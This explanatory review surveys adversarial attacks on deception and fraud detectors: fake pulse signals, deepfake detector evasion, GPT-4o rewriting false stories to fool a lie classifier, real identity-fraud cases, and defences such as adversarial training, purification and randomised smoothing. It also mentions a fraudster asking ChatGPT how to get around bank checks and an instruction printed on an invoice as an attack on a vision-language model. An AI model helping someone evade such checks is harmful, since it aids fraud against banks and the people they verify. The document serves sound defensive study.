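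| Method | Average error without the light | Average error with the light | Reading closer to the target than to the real pulse | Reading on the mask within 2 beats of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 beats | 26.9 beats | 29.8% | 100% |
| CHROM | 0.16 beats | 2.7 beats | 5.9% | 75.0% |
| POS | 0.07 beats | 102.8 beats | 93.0% | 99.2% |

The attack transferred very well to POS and poorly to CHROM. CHROM includes a filter that discards rates below 42 or above 240 beats per minute, and two of the four targets fell outside that range. Without the filter, CHROM's average error rose to 86.3 beats per minute. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore come from the choice of targets, although CHROM also weakened attacks with targets inside the range.

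The mask results suggest that liveness checks that look for a pulse could be fooled. But Speth and colleagues did not test a complete liveness check, and the false pulse was noticeably weaker than a real one, which could help a detector recognise it.

The lamp would be less useful to a nervous liar, who would presumably want the camera to read a calm pulse. Against RPNet, it worked only at 120 and 200 beats per minute, so it seems better suited to making an honest person look agitated. The digital attack could produce a calm reading, since its targets included 60 and 80 beats per minute, but it requires control of the video. An attacker could have that control if the interview ran on the traveller's own computer, as in iBorderCtrl, but not if it took place in a government office with the agency's own camera.

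### Deepfakes with a heartbeat

Some deepfake detectors look for a pulse, assuming that a synthetic face won't have one, but this fails for many face swaps. Harraq cites a 2025 study by Seibold and colleagues, which found that a swapped face can show the pulse of the person in the original video.

The theory should work best for talking-face fakes, in which a generator animates a single photograph to match a recording of speech. These fakes use no real video, so they have no pulse to inherit. Harraq trained classifiers on colour signals from such fakes and from real videos, and varied which part of the signal the classifiers received.

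| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| CHROM signal from the face | 99.8% |
| CHROM signal from the background | 99.8% |
| CHROM signal from the face, with the frames in random order | 52.1% |
| CHROM signal from the face, heart-rate frequencies only | 94.3% |
| CHROM signal from the face, higher frequencies only | 99.2% |
| Output of a model built to extract the pulse | 86.9% |

The background, which has no heartbeat, was as useful to the classifiers as the face. The model designed to find a pulse also did worse than the cruder formula. The classifiers were evidently relying mostly on something other than a pulse, and the high frequencies suggest it was a faint flicker in colour between frames.

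Harraq tested this explanation by using two generators to recreate 199 real videos. When the generators animated a face from the first frame of its own video, they added the flicker, and a classifier could distinguish the copy from the original with an AUC of 77% to 93%. When one generator rebuilt each frame from that same frame, the AUC was only 58%. The flicker probably appears because an animation generator makes small colour errors in each frame and nothing keeps them consistent between frames.

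The finding means an attacker would gain more from removing the fastest changes in a fake's colour signals than from adding an artificial pulse. Removing those changes made 97% of the fakes pass as real, up from 2.0%, while adding a pulse raised the share only to 2.5%. Harraq altered the measured signals, not the videos, so a forger would still have to find a change to the video that had the same effect and survived compression.

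The classifiers also raised many false alarms. One trained on a single family of videos flagged 99.1% of the real videos in another collection as fake, apparently because it had learned to recognise where videos came from. Harraq's classifiers resemble published pulse-based detectors but are not the same systems. The one published detector in the study had an AUC of only 57.5% on the talking-face fakes.

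### Rewriting a lie

The closest thing to a direct attack on a lie detector concerns written text. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 243 true stories about events in the writers' lives and 262 false ones. For the false stories, people read a short summary of somebody else's experience and wrote about it as if it were their own. A language model then rewrote the false stories to make them sound true.

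A language model trained further on labelled examples classified 78% of the original stories correctly. A simpler classifier, which counted words and short phrases, got 64% right. Human readers either judged honesty directly or rated how detailed each story was, since true accounts tend to contain more detail. Their direct judgments were no better than chance even before the rewriting. The ratings of detail were slightly better, with an AUC of 58%.

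In the first experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to make the stories seem truthful to people, in some cases by adding details that nobody could check. This reduced the accuracy of people's ratings to about chance. It did not affect the word-counting classifier, and it lowered the other classifier's accuracy to 71% at worst.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the stories to fool either human readers or the word-counting classifier. It received a description of how the readers would judge the stories when the target was people, and the classifier's ten most important words and phrases, along with its score for the story, when the target was the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51% on stories aimed at it but stayed at 63% on stories aimed at people. Human readers, by contrast, had an AUC of 50% on stories aimed at them and 61% on stories aimed at the classifier.

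Kleinberg and colleagues altered only the false stories, so overall accuracy understates the attack's effect on them. The word-counting classifier accepted 20% of the false stories as true before the attack and 45% after it. It accepted only 46% of the true stories to begin with, so after the attack it accepted true and false stories at almost the same rate.

This was a weak attack by the standards of the field. GPT-4o had one attempt at each story and received no feedback. The changes were modest, and another group of readers found that the rewritten stories fitted the original summaries as well as the original stories had. But the attacker knew what the classifier relied on, which an outsider usually wouldn't. The experiment didn't target the stronger classifier, so it shows only that the weaker one was easy to fool.

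The rewriting left a difference in length that a better detector might use. False stories aimed at the classifier averaged 215 words and true ones 358, a much bigger gap than in the originals. A more careful attacker could presumably correct this by asking for longer text.

These results apply most directly to written insurance claims and similar statements, which the writer has time to revise. Someone could use a language model to prepare a story for a live interview, but would still have to deliver it and answer unexpected questions.

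### Attacking a video lie detector

Many video lie detectors use measurements of facial expression, so attacks on expression recognition are indirect evidence that these detectors are vulnerable. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) cites earlier work in which a small adversarial patch made a model mistake anger for happiness, or sadness for a neutral expression. But misreading an emotion doesn't necessarily make a detector misjudge whether someone is lying, because a happy face doesn't prove honesty and the detector may combine expressions with gaze, voice and changes over time.

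Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that adversarial attacks had not yet reached deception research, and it is unclear whether anyone has since attacked a video lie detector directly. The pulse attacks changed the measured heart rate and the attacks on expression recognition changed the emotion label, but those studies did not test whether either change would make a liar seem truthful. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues used recordings that had been altered to fool a detector.

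A white-box attack would very probably work, because GenLie's code is public and Speth and colleagues have shown that an attacker can optimise small changes across a whole video clip. Interpreting the result would be harder. If a detector already misses 70% of lies, an attack can fool it on the remaining 30%, but the detector offered little protection even before the attack.

A liar may be able to fool a detector by changing their behaviour, without altering the video. They can rehearse the story, keep it simple, sit still or show more emotion. Miah and colleagues describe research on how liars prepare in this way and adjust to their listener's reactions. They also suggest that detectors did worse on one of the laboratory datasets because its participants could mask visible and audible signs of lying. In their tests of language models, one model classified a false statement as truthful because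 the speaker exaggerated their emotions. Such changes in behaviour can be large, and they require no knowledge of the model's weights. The camera also captures them intact, unlike most perturbations.

A pulse is harder to control, but a person can make it difficult to measure by moving. RPNet's average error was 0.06 beats per minute for people who kept almost still and 2.1 beats per minute in the deception dataset, where people moved more. An examiner might treat constant movement as suspicious, though an honest person may fidget too.

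A liar who changes their behaviour may still be caught, since they usually can't know which cues a model uses. If the model has mostly learned to recognise particular speakers or cameras, a calm manner may make no difference. If it relies on behaviour, a calm manner may fool it, and better training may not fix this. Developers can train a model to ignore a pattern of pixel noise because honest people don't produce one, but training it to flag calm, well-prepared speakers would also make it flag honest people who speak that way.

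## Do fraudsters use these methods?

Fraudsters get past automated identity checks, sometimes with deepfakes, but there appears to be no public case of a fraudster using a perturbation optimised against a detector. Either criminals don't bother with such attacks, or nobody recognises them afterwards.

### The cheapest route that works

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case for the first explanation. They argue that criminals run a business and weigh what an attack will earn against what it will cost, so a criminal who can succeed with a crude trick has no reason to use a more expensive, sophisticated one. Four of the six researchers worked in industry, at companies including Meta and Norton.

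Apruzzese and his colleagues first looked for real incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the study, Apruzzese says that they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. In 2020, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data.

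The group then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image models to check logos and page layouts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. All 100 had simpler explanations. For example, 25 showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images, and 16 left the name out. Many pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-reading software for decades.

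This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident a page was harmless. They also judged the screenshots by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the pages were made.

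Their third piece of evidence is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors. Four teams fooled every detector with every page. The winners, two people from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries because they understood web pages well. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated search. A single person finished third with 608 queries after 12 days, while the winners submitted their last entry on day 42. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the human effort behind an attack. That is fair, but the number of days is not a good measure either, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

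Real systems also have more than one layer of checks. Facebook, for instance, looks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before it classifies a post's content. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer blocked them, so they learn little that would help them improve the attack. Academic experiments seldom include such obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that only 20% tested a real system.

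Later work has mostly repeated this conclusion with little new evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out many of them, with no malicious purpose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still relies on Apruzzese's work for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients.

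### Forty-six bank accounts

In March 2026, prosecutors told a court in Amsterdam that a man had opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The bank asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. The man submitted doctored pictures of his own face. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID.

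The scheme collapsed after one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely.

The court convicted him in June and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended. He also has to pay ABN AMRO just over €13,000 in compensation (Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026)), about twice what the prosecutors had requested. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a Dutch newspaper report, says that he opened 47 accounts over several months and that criminals used some of them for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a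 caller pretends to work for the victim's bank.

*Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by Brightside, which sells security training, reports that the man used face-swap software to blend his own features with the photo on each document. The result was in effect a face morph, and it only had to pass an automated comparison of two faces. According to Brightside, public reports do not establish whether he uploaded the selfies as files or injected them into the camera feed.

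Nothing in these reports suggests that he optimised the pictures against the bank's software. They also don't include how many applications the bank rejected, so 46 accounts could represent a very high success rate or a low one.

Brightside describes a similar case in Hong Kong, where police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards. The group had merged a fraudster's face with the photo on each card. About 30 of the applications succeeded, or roughly 68%.

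AI can also help fraudsters who only have to deceive people and never face a detector. In October 2026, Dutch police arrested two suspects in a scheme that took €380,000 from about 170 people in the three weeks that investigators could see the group's servers. *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (Politie, 2026) explains that the group had used AI to make dozens of voice recordings for different banks and situations. A recording warned the victim about suspicious activity and asked them to press 1 to reach a supposed bank employee. *Rotterdam police arrest AI scammers over €400k thefts* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the callers persuaded victims to install an app that read the chip on their bank card.

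### What vendors count

Companies that sell identity checks publish much larger numbers. Brightside mentions vendor estimates that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, but warns that most such figures come from companies that profit from concern about deepfakes.

These figures measure attempts, not accounts opened or money lost. A vendor can count only the attempts it detects, so the reported share of deepfakes depends on how well its detector catches each kind of fake. Suppose it catches 90% of printed photos and other simple fakes but only half of the deepfakes. If deepfakes then make up 20% of the attempts it detects, they make up about 31% of all attempts. An optimised perturbation that works would be missing from the figures, and the vendor would probably record a failed one as an ordinary deepfake.

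### When an optimised attack would pay

The three main options for a fraudster differ more in preparation than in computing costs.

| | Ordinary deepfake | Injected video | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Pictures or recordings of the victim and a generator | A deepfake or recording, and software that poses as a camera | A fake, and either a good surrogate model or many queries |
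| Skill | Little | Some, but less with a ready-made tool | A lot, unless someone else has built a tool |
| Computing cost per fake | Low | Low, though live face-swapping needs a fast computer | Often low once the attack works |
| Common reasons for failure | The detector recognises the fake, or the face or voice doesn't match | The system notices the false camera | The attack doesn't transfer, or compression weakens it |

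Fraudsters can also combine these options. For example, a fraudster who has already paid for an injection tool may find it easier to add a perturbation, because the perturbation then reaches the system without passing through a lens.

The extra work of optimising a fake is worthwhile if

n × (p₂ − p₁) × G > F + n × c

where n is the number of attempts, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the perturbation, and G is the average gain from a success. F is the cost of developing the attack, and c is the extra cost of each attempt.

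In the Hong Kong case, about 30 of the 44 applications succeeded without any known optimisation, so a perfect attack could have added only about 14 accounts, and fewer if some applications failed for reasons unrelated to the face. If the bank had stopped 95% of the ordinary fakes, about two would have succeeded, and a perfect attack could have added about 42.

The formula also shows why Apruzzese and colleagues' argument may not hold forever. Criminals use simple fakes because they work. If detectors get much better at catching them, optimisation will become more valuable, and past cases will be a poor guide to what criminals do next. Optimisation is also more worthwhile at scale, since a dishonest clinic that submits many scans can spread F over all of them.

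### Could the attacks become cheap?

In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, who was head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark. He thought optimising an adversarial example was less expensive.

This explains why criminals had little interest in 2022, but that could change. AI models can now write much of the code for such a tool, which lowers F. One skilled developer can also sell the tool to many people who don't understand it. Something similar has already happened with injection. Brightside cites reporting by *MIT Technology Review* that sellers on about two dozen Telegram channels offered stolen biometric data, deepfake generators and virtual-camera software. It also reports that the man in the ABN AMRO case had asked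 ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how to get around the checks.

Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle, given how little Abdullah and colleagues needed to produce their adversarial faces. Attackers also don't need to calculate gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that random search can work instead. The fourth-placed team in the phishing contest probably did something similar, and a coding assistant could set up such a search for someone with little experience.

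However, even with cheaper code, an attacker still needs a surrogate that resembles the bank's detector, or enough answers from the real one to guide the search. The phishing contest allowed unlimited submissions and returned a probability each time, which a bank is unlikely to do. A popular tool may also leave the same pattern in every customer's fakes, and developers could train their detectors on it. Berlin thought this common mark would be expensive to avoid.

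AI-written code therefore seems most likely to help criminals who already have a copy of the detector, such as a commercial product that anyone can buy and test. It would help much less against a private model that reveals almost nothing.

### What would prove that it had happened?

Some attacks on AI systems never become public. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) interviewed developers and found evidence of semi-automated fraud. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and found incidents that the media had not covered, though they seemed less common than other security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on these systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. All three papers discuss a much broader category than adversarial examples, so they support the claim that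 companies keep incidents quiet but don't show that criminals optimise perturbations.

The clearest proof that a fraudster used these methods would be a surrogate detector on their computer, along with a program for lowering the score it gives a fake and saved versions of the same fake with steadily falling scores. A long series of nearly identical submissions in a bank's records, each slightly closer to passing, could also reveal a search for a version the detector would accept.

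If investigators recovered both the original fake x and the submitted version x + δ, they could test the change directly. They would calculate

m(x) − m(x + δ)

which is how far the change lowered the detector's margin, and compare it with the effect of many random patterns of the same size. An optimised perturbation should have a far larger effect, as in the earlier example of a linear detector. Investigators would also have to rule out ordinary editing, such as JPEG compression, as the cause.

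The submitted file alone is much less informative. Investigators could add slight noise or crop the picture and see whether the detector's answer changes, but it might also change for an ordinary fake that only just passed. Apruzzese and colleagues think the only way to be completely certain is to ask the attacker.

None of the fraud cases above includes public evidence of this kind, and a criminal trial may never produce it. Prosecutors have to prove that someone used a false identity, but they don't have to explain why the software accepted it, so a fraudster who had optimised every picture could be convicted without anyone checking for a perturbation.

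## Which changes to a detector make it harder to fool?

The most common way to harden a detector is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues, who made projected gradient descent the standard attack, also built this defence around it. If θ stands for the detector's weights, y for the correct label and L for the training error, the aim is to

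minimise over θ the average of [the highest L(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

The part in brackets is the problem the attacker solves, and the rest is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the developers search for perturbations that fool the detector with its current weights, then adjust the weights so that it classifies the perturbed images correctly. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. If each search takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

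A version of adversarial training that needs less computation creates the adversarial examples once, from an ordinary model, and mixes them into the training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a January 2026 benchmark from the company Thales, tests this version on five detectors. The researchers used three attacks: a single gradient step, projected gradient descent, and FPBA, which also perturbs an image's frequencies. They trained the detectors on one collection of deepfakes, with adversarial examples making up 20% of the data, and tested them on that collection and on another whose face swaps were made with a different method. The table shows the attacks' average success rate when the attacker's surrogate model had the same design as the target and when it did not.

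| Training | Familiar data, same design | Familiar data, other design | Unfamiliar data, same design | Unfamiliar data, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks, own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

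The gains on familiar data were large, but on unfamiliar data the attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. The researchers suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the noise these attacks leave on one collection of images, and their detailed results support this. Detectors trained on projected gradient descent stopped almost every attack of that kind, but a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step still fooled them 7% to 43% of the time. When the researchers trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third, the third attack succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, even on familiar data with a surrogate of the same design.

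The attacks may not have caused all of the failures on unfamiliar data. The success rate counts every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack, and the ordinary detectors had an AUC of only 79.8% on that data. Adversarial training raised this AUC to between 81.7% and 82.9%, and it changed the AUC on familiar data by about one point at most. In theory, hardening should make a detector rely less on fragile evidence and lose some accuracy on ordinary fakes. The lack of any real loss is another hint that the detectors had learned to recognise the attacks' noise instead.

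A more serious limitation is that the researchers built all the test attacks against the original detectors. An attacker who had the hardened detector would run the search on that one instead. The 1.1% is therefore a poor measure of resistance to new attacks, although it does show how well hardening works against the old ones.

### The record of broken defences

Many defences that looked strong have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for recognising adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers defeated six of these completely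 and one partly. The form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues designed did not depend on this effect.

Some defences, such as rounding pixel values, leave the attacker without a useful gradient for finding adversarial examples, but those examples still exist. The attacker can run the defence normally to obtain the score, then calculate the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several runs.

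Inventors' own adaptive attacks are not enough to show that a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried such attacks. Inventors have little incentive to find the best attack on their own work, and when a poorly designed attack fails, it makes the defence look strong. These studies mostly concerned object recognition, but I see no obvious reason why fraud detectors would be easier to protect.

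### Evidence that attackers overlook

Another approach is to base the detector on evidence that existing attacks don't alter. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) first tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on the adversarial faces that Abdullah and colleagues had created. D³ classified 81.9% of the images correctly, and the other six classified between 48.7% and 66.0% correctly.

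Their remedy uses the frequencies in an image. A mathematical transform converts each patch into a list of coefficients c, which show how strongly each frequency is present. The detector then summarises the coefficients by their mean, their variance, their skewness (how lopsided they are) and their kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((c − μ)/σ)⁴

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values, and a few extreme values raise it quickly. If a spike of ten standard deviations replaces one of 1,000 normally distributed coefficients, the variance rises by only about 10%, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to nearly 11. Upsampling in many generators leaves such spikes. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that attacks guided by ordinary image models correct the mean and variance but are not driven to correct the kurtosis.

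The clearest evidence comes from the frequency detector that had done worst in Abdullah and colleagues' tests. The most effective attack had reduced its catch rate by 88%. With the new statistics, the reduction was 10%. The method helped much less with Patch-Forensics, where the reduction went from 73% to 59%. (Abdullah and colleagues had measured a reduction of only 41% for the original version of that detector, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.)

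The headline result, a rise in D³'s accuracy from 81.9% to 97.15%, is harder to interpret. Shahjahan and colleagues used the published weights for the original D³, but they trained their own version partly on ordinary fakes from StyleCLIP, the generator used in the attack, and added a branch that analyses the image's noise. They report accuracies of 85%, 79% and 80% with simpler statistics in place of kurtosis, which suggests that training on StyleCLIP fakes does not by itself explain the gain. But they write that they ran no such comparisons after adding the noise branch. If the simpler versions lacked that branch, kurtosis alone does not explain the rise to 97.15%.

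The main tests left out attacks that add noise because the noise damages the picture, although that damage may not matter in a fully automated check. In a side test on RAID, average precision (a measure of how well the detector ranks fakes above real images) rose only slightly, from 85.7% to 87.3%.

Shahjahan and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on the improved frequency detector. They adjusted the generator so that the kurtosis of its fakes matched that of real photographs, and the detector's catch rate fell by about 30%. That is far better than 88%, but they call the experiment preliminary, and it shows that an attacker can target kurtosis once they know the detector uses it.

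### Filtering out the perturbation

Purification leaves the detector unchanged and cleans the input first. The simplest purifiers blur, compress or round the data. Newer ones use a diffusion model. They mix the input x with random noise,

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

and the model then removes the noise step by step. Here a is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The mixing shrinks the attacker's perturbation and buries it in noise, so the reconstruction is unlikely to restore it. It may not restore the traces of synthesis either, and then the purified fake passes as genuine.

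Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, try to avoid this by purifying strongly only when a recording looks suspicious. They trained the diffusion model on both human and synthetic speech, so that it would not simply turn one into the other. If g(x) is the detector's "genuine" score and P(x) is a lightly purified copy, they calculate

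d = g(x) − g(P(x))

Light purification should hardly change the score of an ordinary recording, but it should disrupt a finely tuned perturbation and lower the "genuine" score. If the score changes by more than a limit set from ordinary recordings, the system purifies the recording strongly and scores it again.

The table gives equal error rates. The ordinary attacks knew the detector's weights but not the defence.

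| Detector | Ordinary attacks, no defence | Ordinary attacks, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 46.5–61.9% | 2.1–5.0% | 25.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 20.7–26.5% | 1.6–4.6% | 13.3% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 38.5–57.5% | 15.7–21.4% | Not tested |

The adaptive attack worked mostly by keeping d just below the limit. The system had flagged more than 90% of ordinary adversarial recordings but flagged only about a third of the adaptive ones. The defence still helped, because the error rates in the same test were higher without it, at 64.2% for AASIST and 23.3% for RawGAT-ST.

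However, its advantage over simpler methods largely disappeared. On AASIST, rounding the loudness values gave an error rate of 16.7% under an adaptive attack, but raised the error on ordinary recordings from 0% to 3.3%. On RawGAT-ST, purifying every recording equally gave 14.2%, which differs from 13.3% by about one recording in a test with 120 fakes. Kayhan and Yan limited the attack to 20 steps because each step took a lot of computation, and they warn that a longer attack might be more effective.

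The method is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took 8 to 15 seconds on average to process an ordinary recording and 31 to 52 seconds to process an adversarial one. That might be acceptable for a recorded insurance statement but not for a caller waiting on the line.

A filter can also be used just to detect attacked images. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) replaced each pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 square around it and measured how much the detector's log-odds changed. They tested six detectors built on the same version of CLIP. With one, EFFORT, the size of the change separated attacked from unattacked images with an AUC of 81% to 98%, depending on the type of fake. The results for the other five were much less consistent.

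JPEG compression at a quality setting of 80 reduced EFFORT's AUC to between 58% and 79%, and at 70 or below the signal was almost useless. These tests included no adaptive attack, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an image optimised against EFFORT might evade both detection and the filter test.

Two of the same team's earlier methods failed even without an attacker trying to evade them. One measured how eight detectors responded to cropping. It had an AUC of 98% at first, but it wrongly flagged an estimated 87% of heavily compressed JPEG images as attacks. The other looked for unusual values inside a network. It separated adversarial images from the others perfectly in a pilot with 100 images of each kind, but on the full set of 24,404 images it caught none of the team's own 1,002 adversarial images.

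Some defences learn to recognise the attack itself. *SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a neural network rewrites fake speech to evade detection. Its defence passes each recording through a second generative network and compares the input with the output. Speech that a network has already rewritten should change less in this pass than human speech does. The attacks reduced average accuracy on one dataset from 95% to 60%, and the defence reached 98%. However, the attacking networks had been trained to fool ordinary detectors, and an attacker who knew about the comparison could train them against it too.

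### Combining unlike detectors

A perturbation that fools one detector may not fool another that relies on different evidence. *HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines five models that differ in training data, image resolution and pretrained network. Its final score is essentially a weighted average of the models' log-odds.

The combination handles ordinary damage well. It stayed above 97.9% accuracy when Wu and colleagues compressed, resized or blurred images it had not seen in training. It also classified 93.2% of images correctly after they had been processed several times, compared with 84.2% for the best rival. Variety was only part of the reason, since on the distorted images in a 2026 competition the best single model had an AUC of 89.7%, compared with 90.9% for the full combination.

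None of these tests included an adversarial attack. Combining different models offers little protection in principle against an attacker who has all five, because their weighted average has a gradient like any other detector. One of the combination's rules could even help the attacker, because it discards the high-resolution model's answer if at least three of the other four models disagree with it. Three of those four are successive versions of one network, and an attacker who fooled those three would also cause the high-resolution model's correct answer to be discarded.

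For another 2026 contest, Kim and colleagues attacked 12 detectors jointly by perturbing 1,002 generated faces by at most 2/255. Eleven of the detectors accepted at least 96% of the images, and the twelfth accepted 83%. At least 71% of the images must have passed all twelve, even if no image failed more than one detector. Some detectors might have missed these faces without the attack, but one detector accepted only 8% of them after ordinary processing and 97% after the attack.

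The images also fooled five groups of detectors that Kim and colleagues had left out of the search, with success rates of 89% to 100%. In the contest, the images fooled the organisers' detectors 90% of the time but other teams' detectors only 58% of the time. An ensemble therefore seems most useful when the attacker cannot guess what is in it.

A stricter rule, which flags an image if any detector classifies it as fake, forces the attacker to fool every detector. It also raises the number of false alarms, because one detector's mistake is enough to flag a real image. Kim and colleagues used a rule close to this, with two detectors, for the detection part of the contest. It caught 99.4% of the organisers' deepfakes but correctly accepted only 43% and 57% of the images in two sets of real photographs. They blame a badly chosen threshold for much of this false-alarm rate.

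### A sturdier image encoder

Vision-language models get all their information about a picture through the image encoder, which makes it a weak point. Developers can replace the encoder with an adversarially trained one. Earlier projects kept the new encoder's output close to the original's so that the language part of the model could still process it, but this limited how robust the encoder could become.

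Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) dropped this restriction in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* and retrained the language part to work with the new encoder. They used encoders whose adversarial training had included huge numbers of captioned images. Under strong attacks, their models answered questions about images correctly 11.7% more often on average than models with the earlier robust encoders. Their captions scored 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people.

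They also tried adversarial training on the complete model, using the same minimisation as before but with L as the error in the model's written answer. This improved accuracy under attack by a further 4.3% when they started from a robust encoder, but made the model worse on both attacked and unattacked images when they started from an ordinary one. A company that wants to harden a document checker should therefore probably make the encoder robust first.

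This is better evidence than most, because Malik and colleagues mainly used white-box attacks on the model under test. The exception was their test of a defence that needs less compute, which randomly transforms the image before passing it to an ordinary model. This defence worked surprisingly well, but the attacker did not know about the transformations and so did not average over them.

It is unclear how much of this applies to fraud detection. The tests covered captions and general questions, where the right answer depends on what people can see. A robust encoder might well stop a perturbation from making the model read $401 as $701. It could be less useful for deciding whether a photograph is synthetic, since an encoder that ignores tiny changes may also ignore the tiny traces a generator leaves. It would do nothing against an instruction printed on an invoice, because that attack works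 when the model reads the text correctly.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

All the defences so far rest on experiments, and a better attack could overturn them. Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, run the model on each and take the most common answer. For a detector with two answers, if a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the same answer, no perturbation shorter than

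R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

The proof works because a small perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If the perturbation has length r, the share of copies with the original answer cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This bound stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

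With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and changing each of an image's 150,528 values by a single brightness level gives

√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52

The guarantee does not cover even that invisible change. It would cover a one-level change to about 6,700 of the values, or 4%. A higher p helps only a little. If 100,000 noisy copies all got the same answer, the operator could be 99.9% confident that p was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95, still short of the 1.52 needed to cover the change. Reaching 1.52 with p = 0.9 would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.19, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would obscure most of the picture.

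A perturbation outside the guaranteed radius may still fail to fool the detector, so a small radius does not prove that the detector is easy to fool. The guarantee also does not show that the detector's answer is right, because the answer is just as stable when the detector confidently accepts a fake as when it confidently rejects one.

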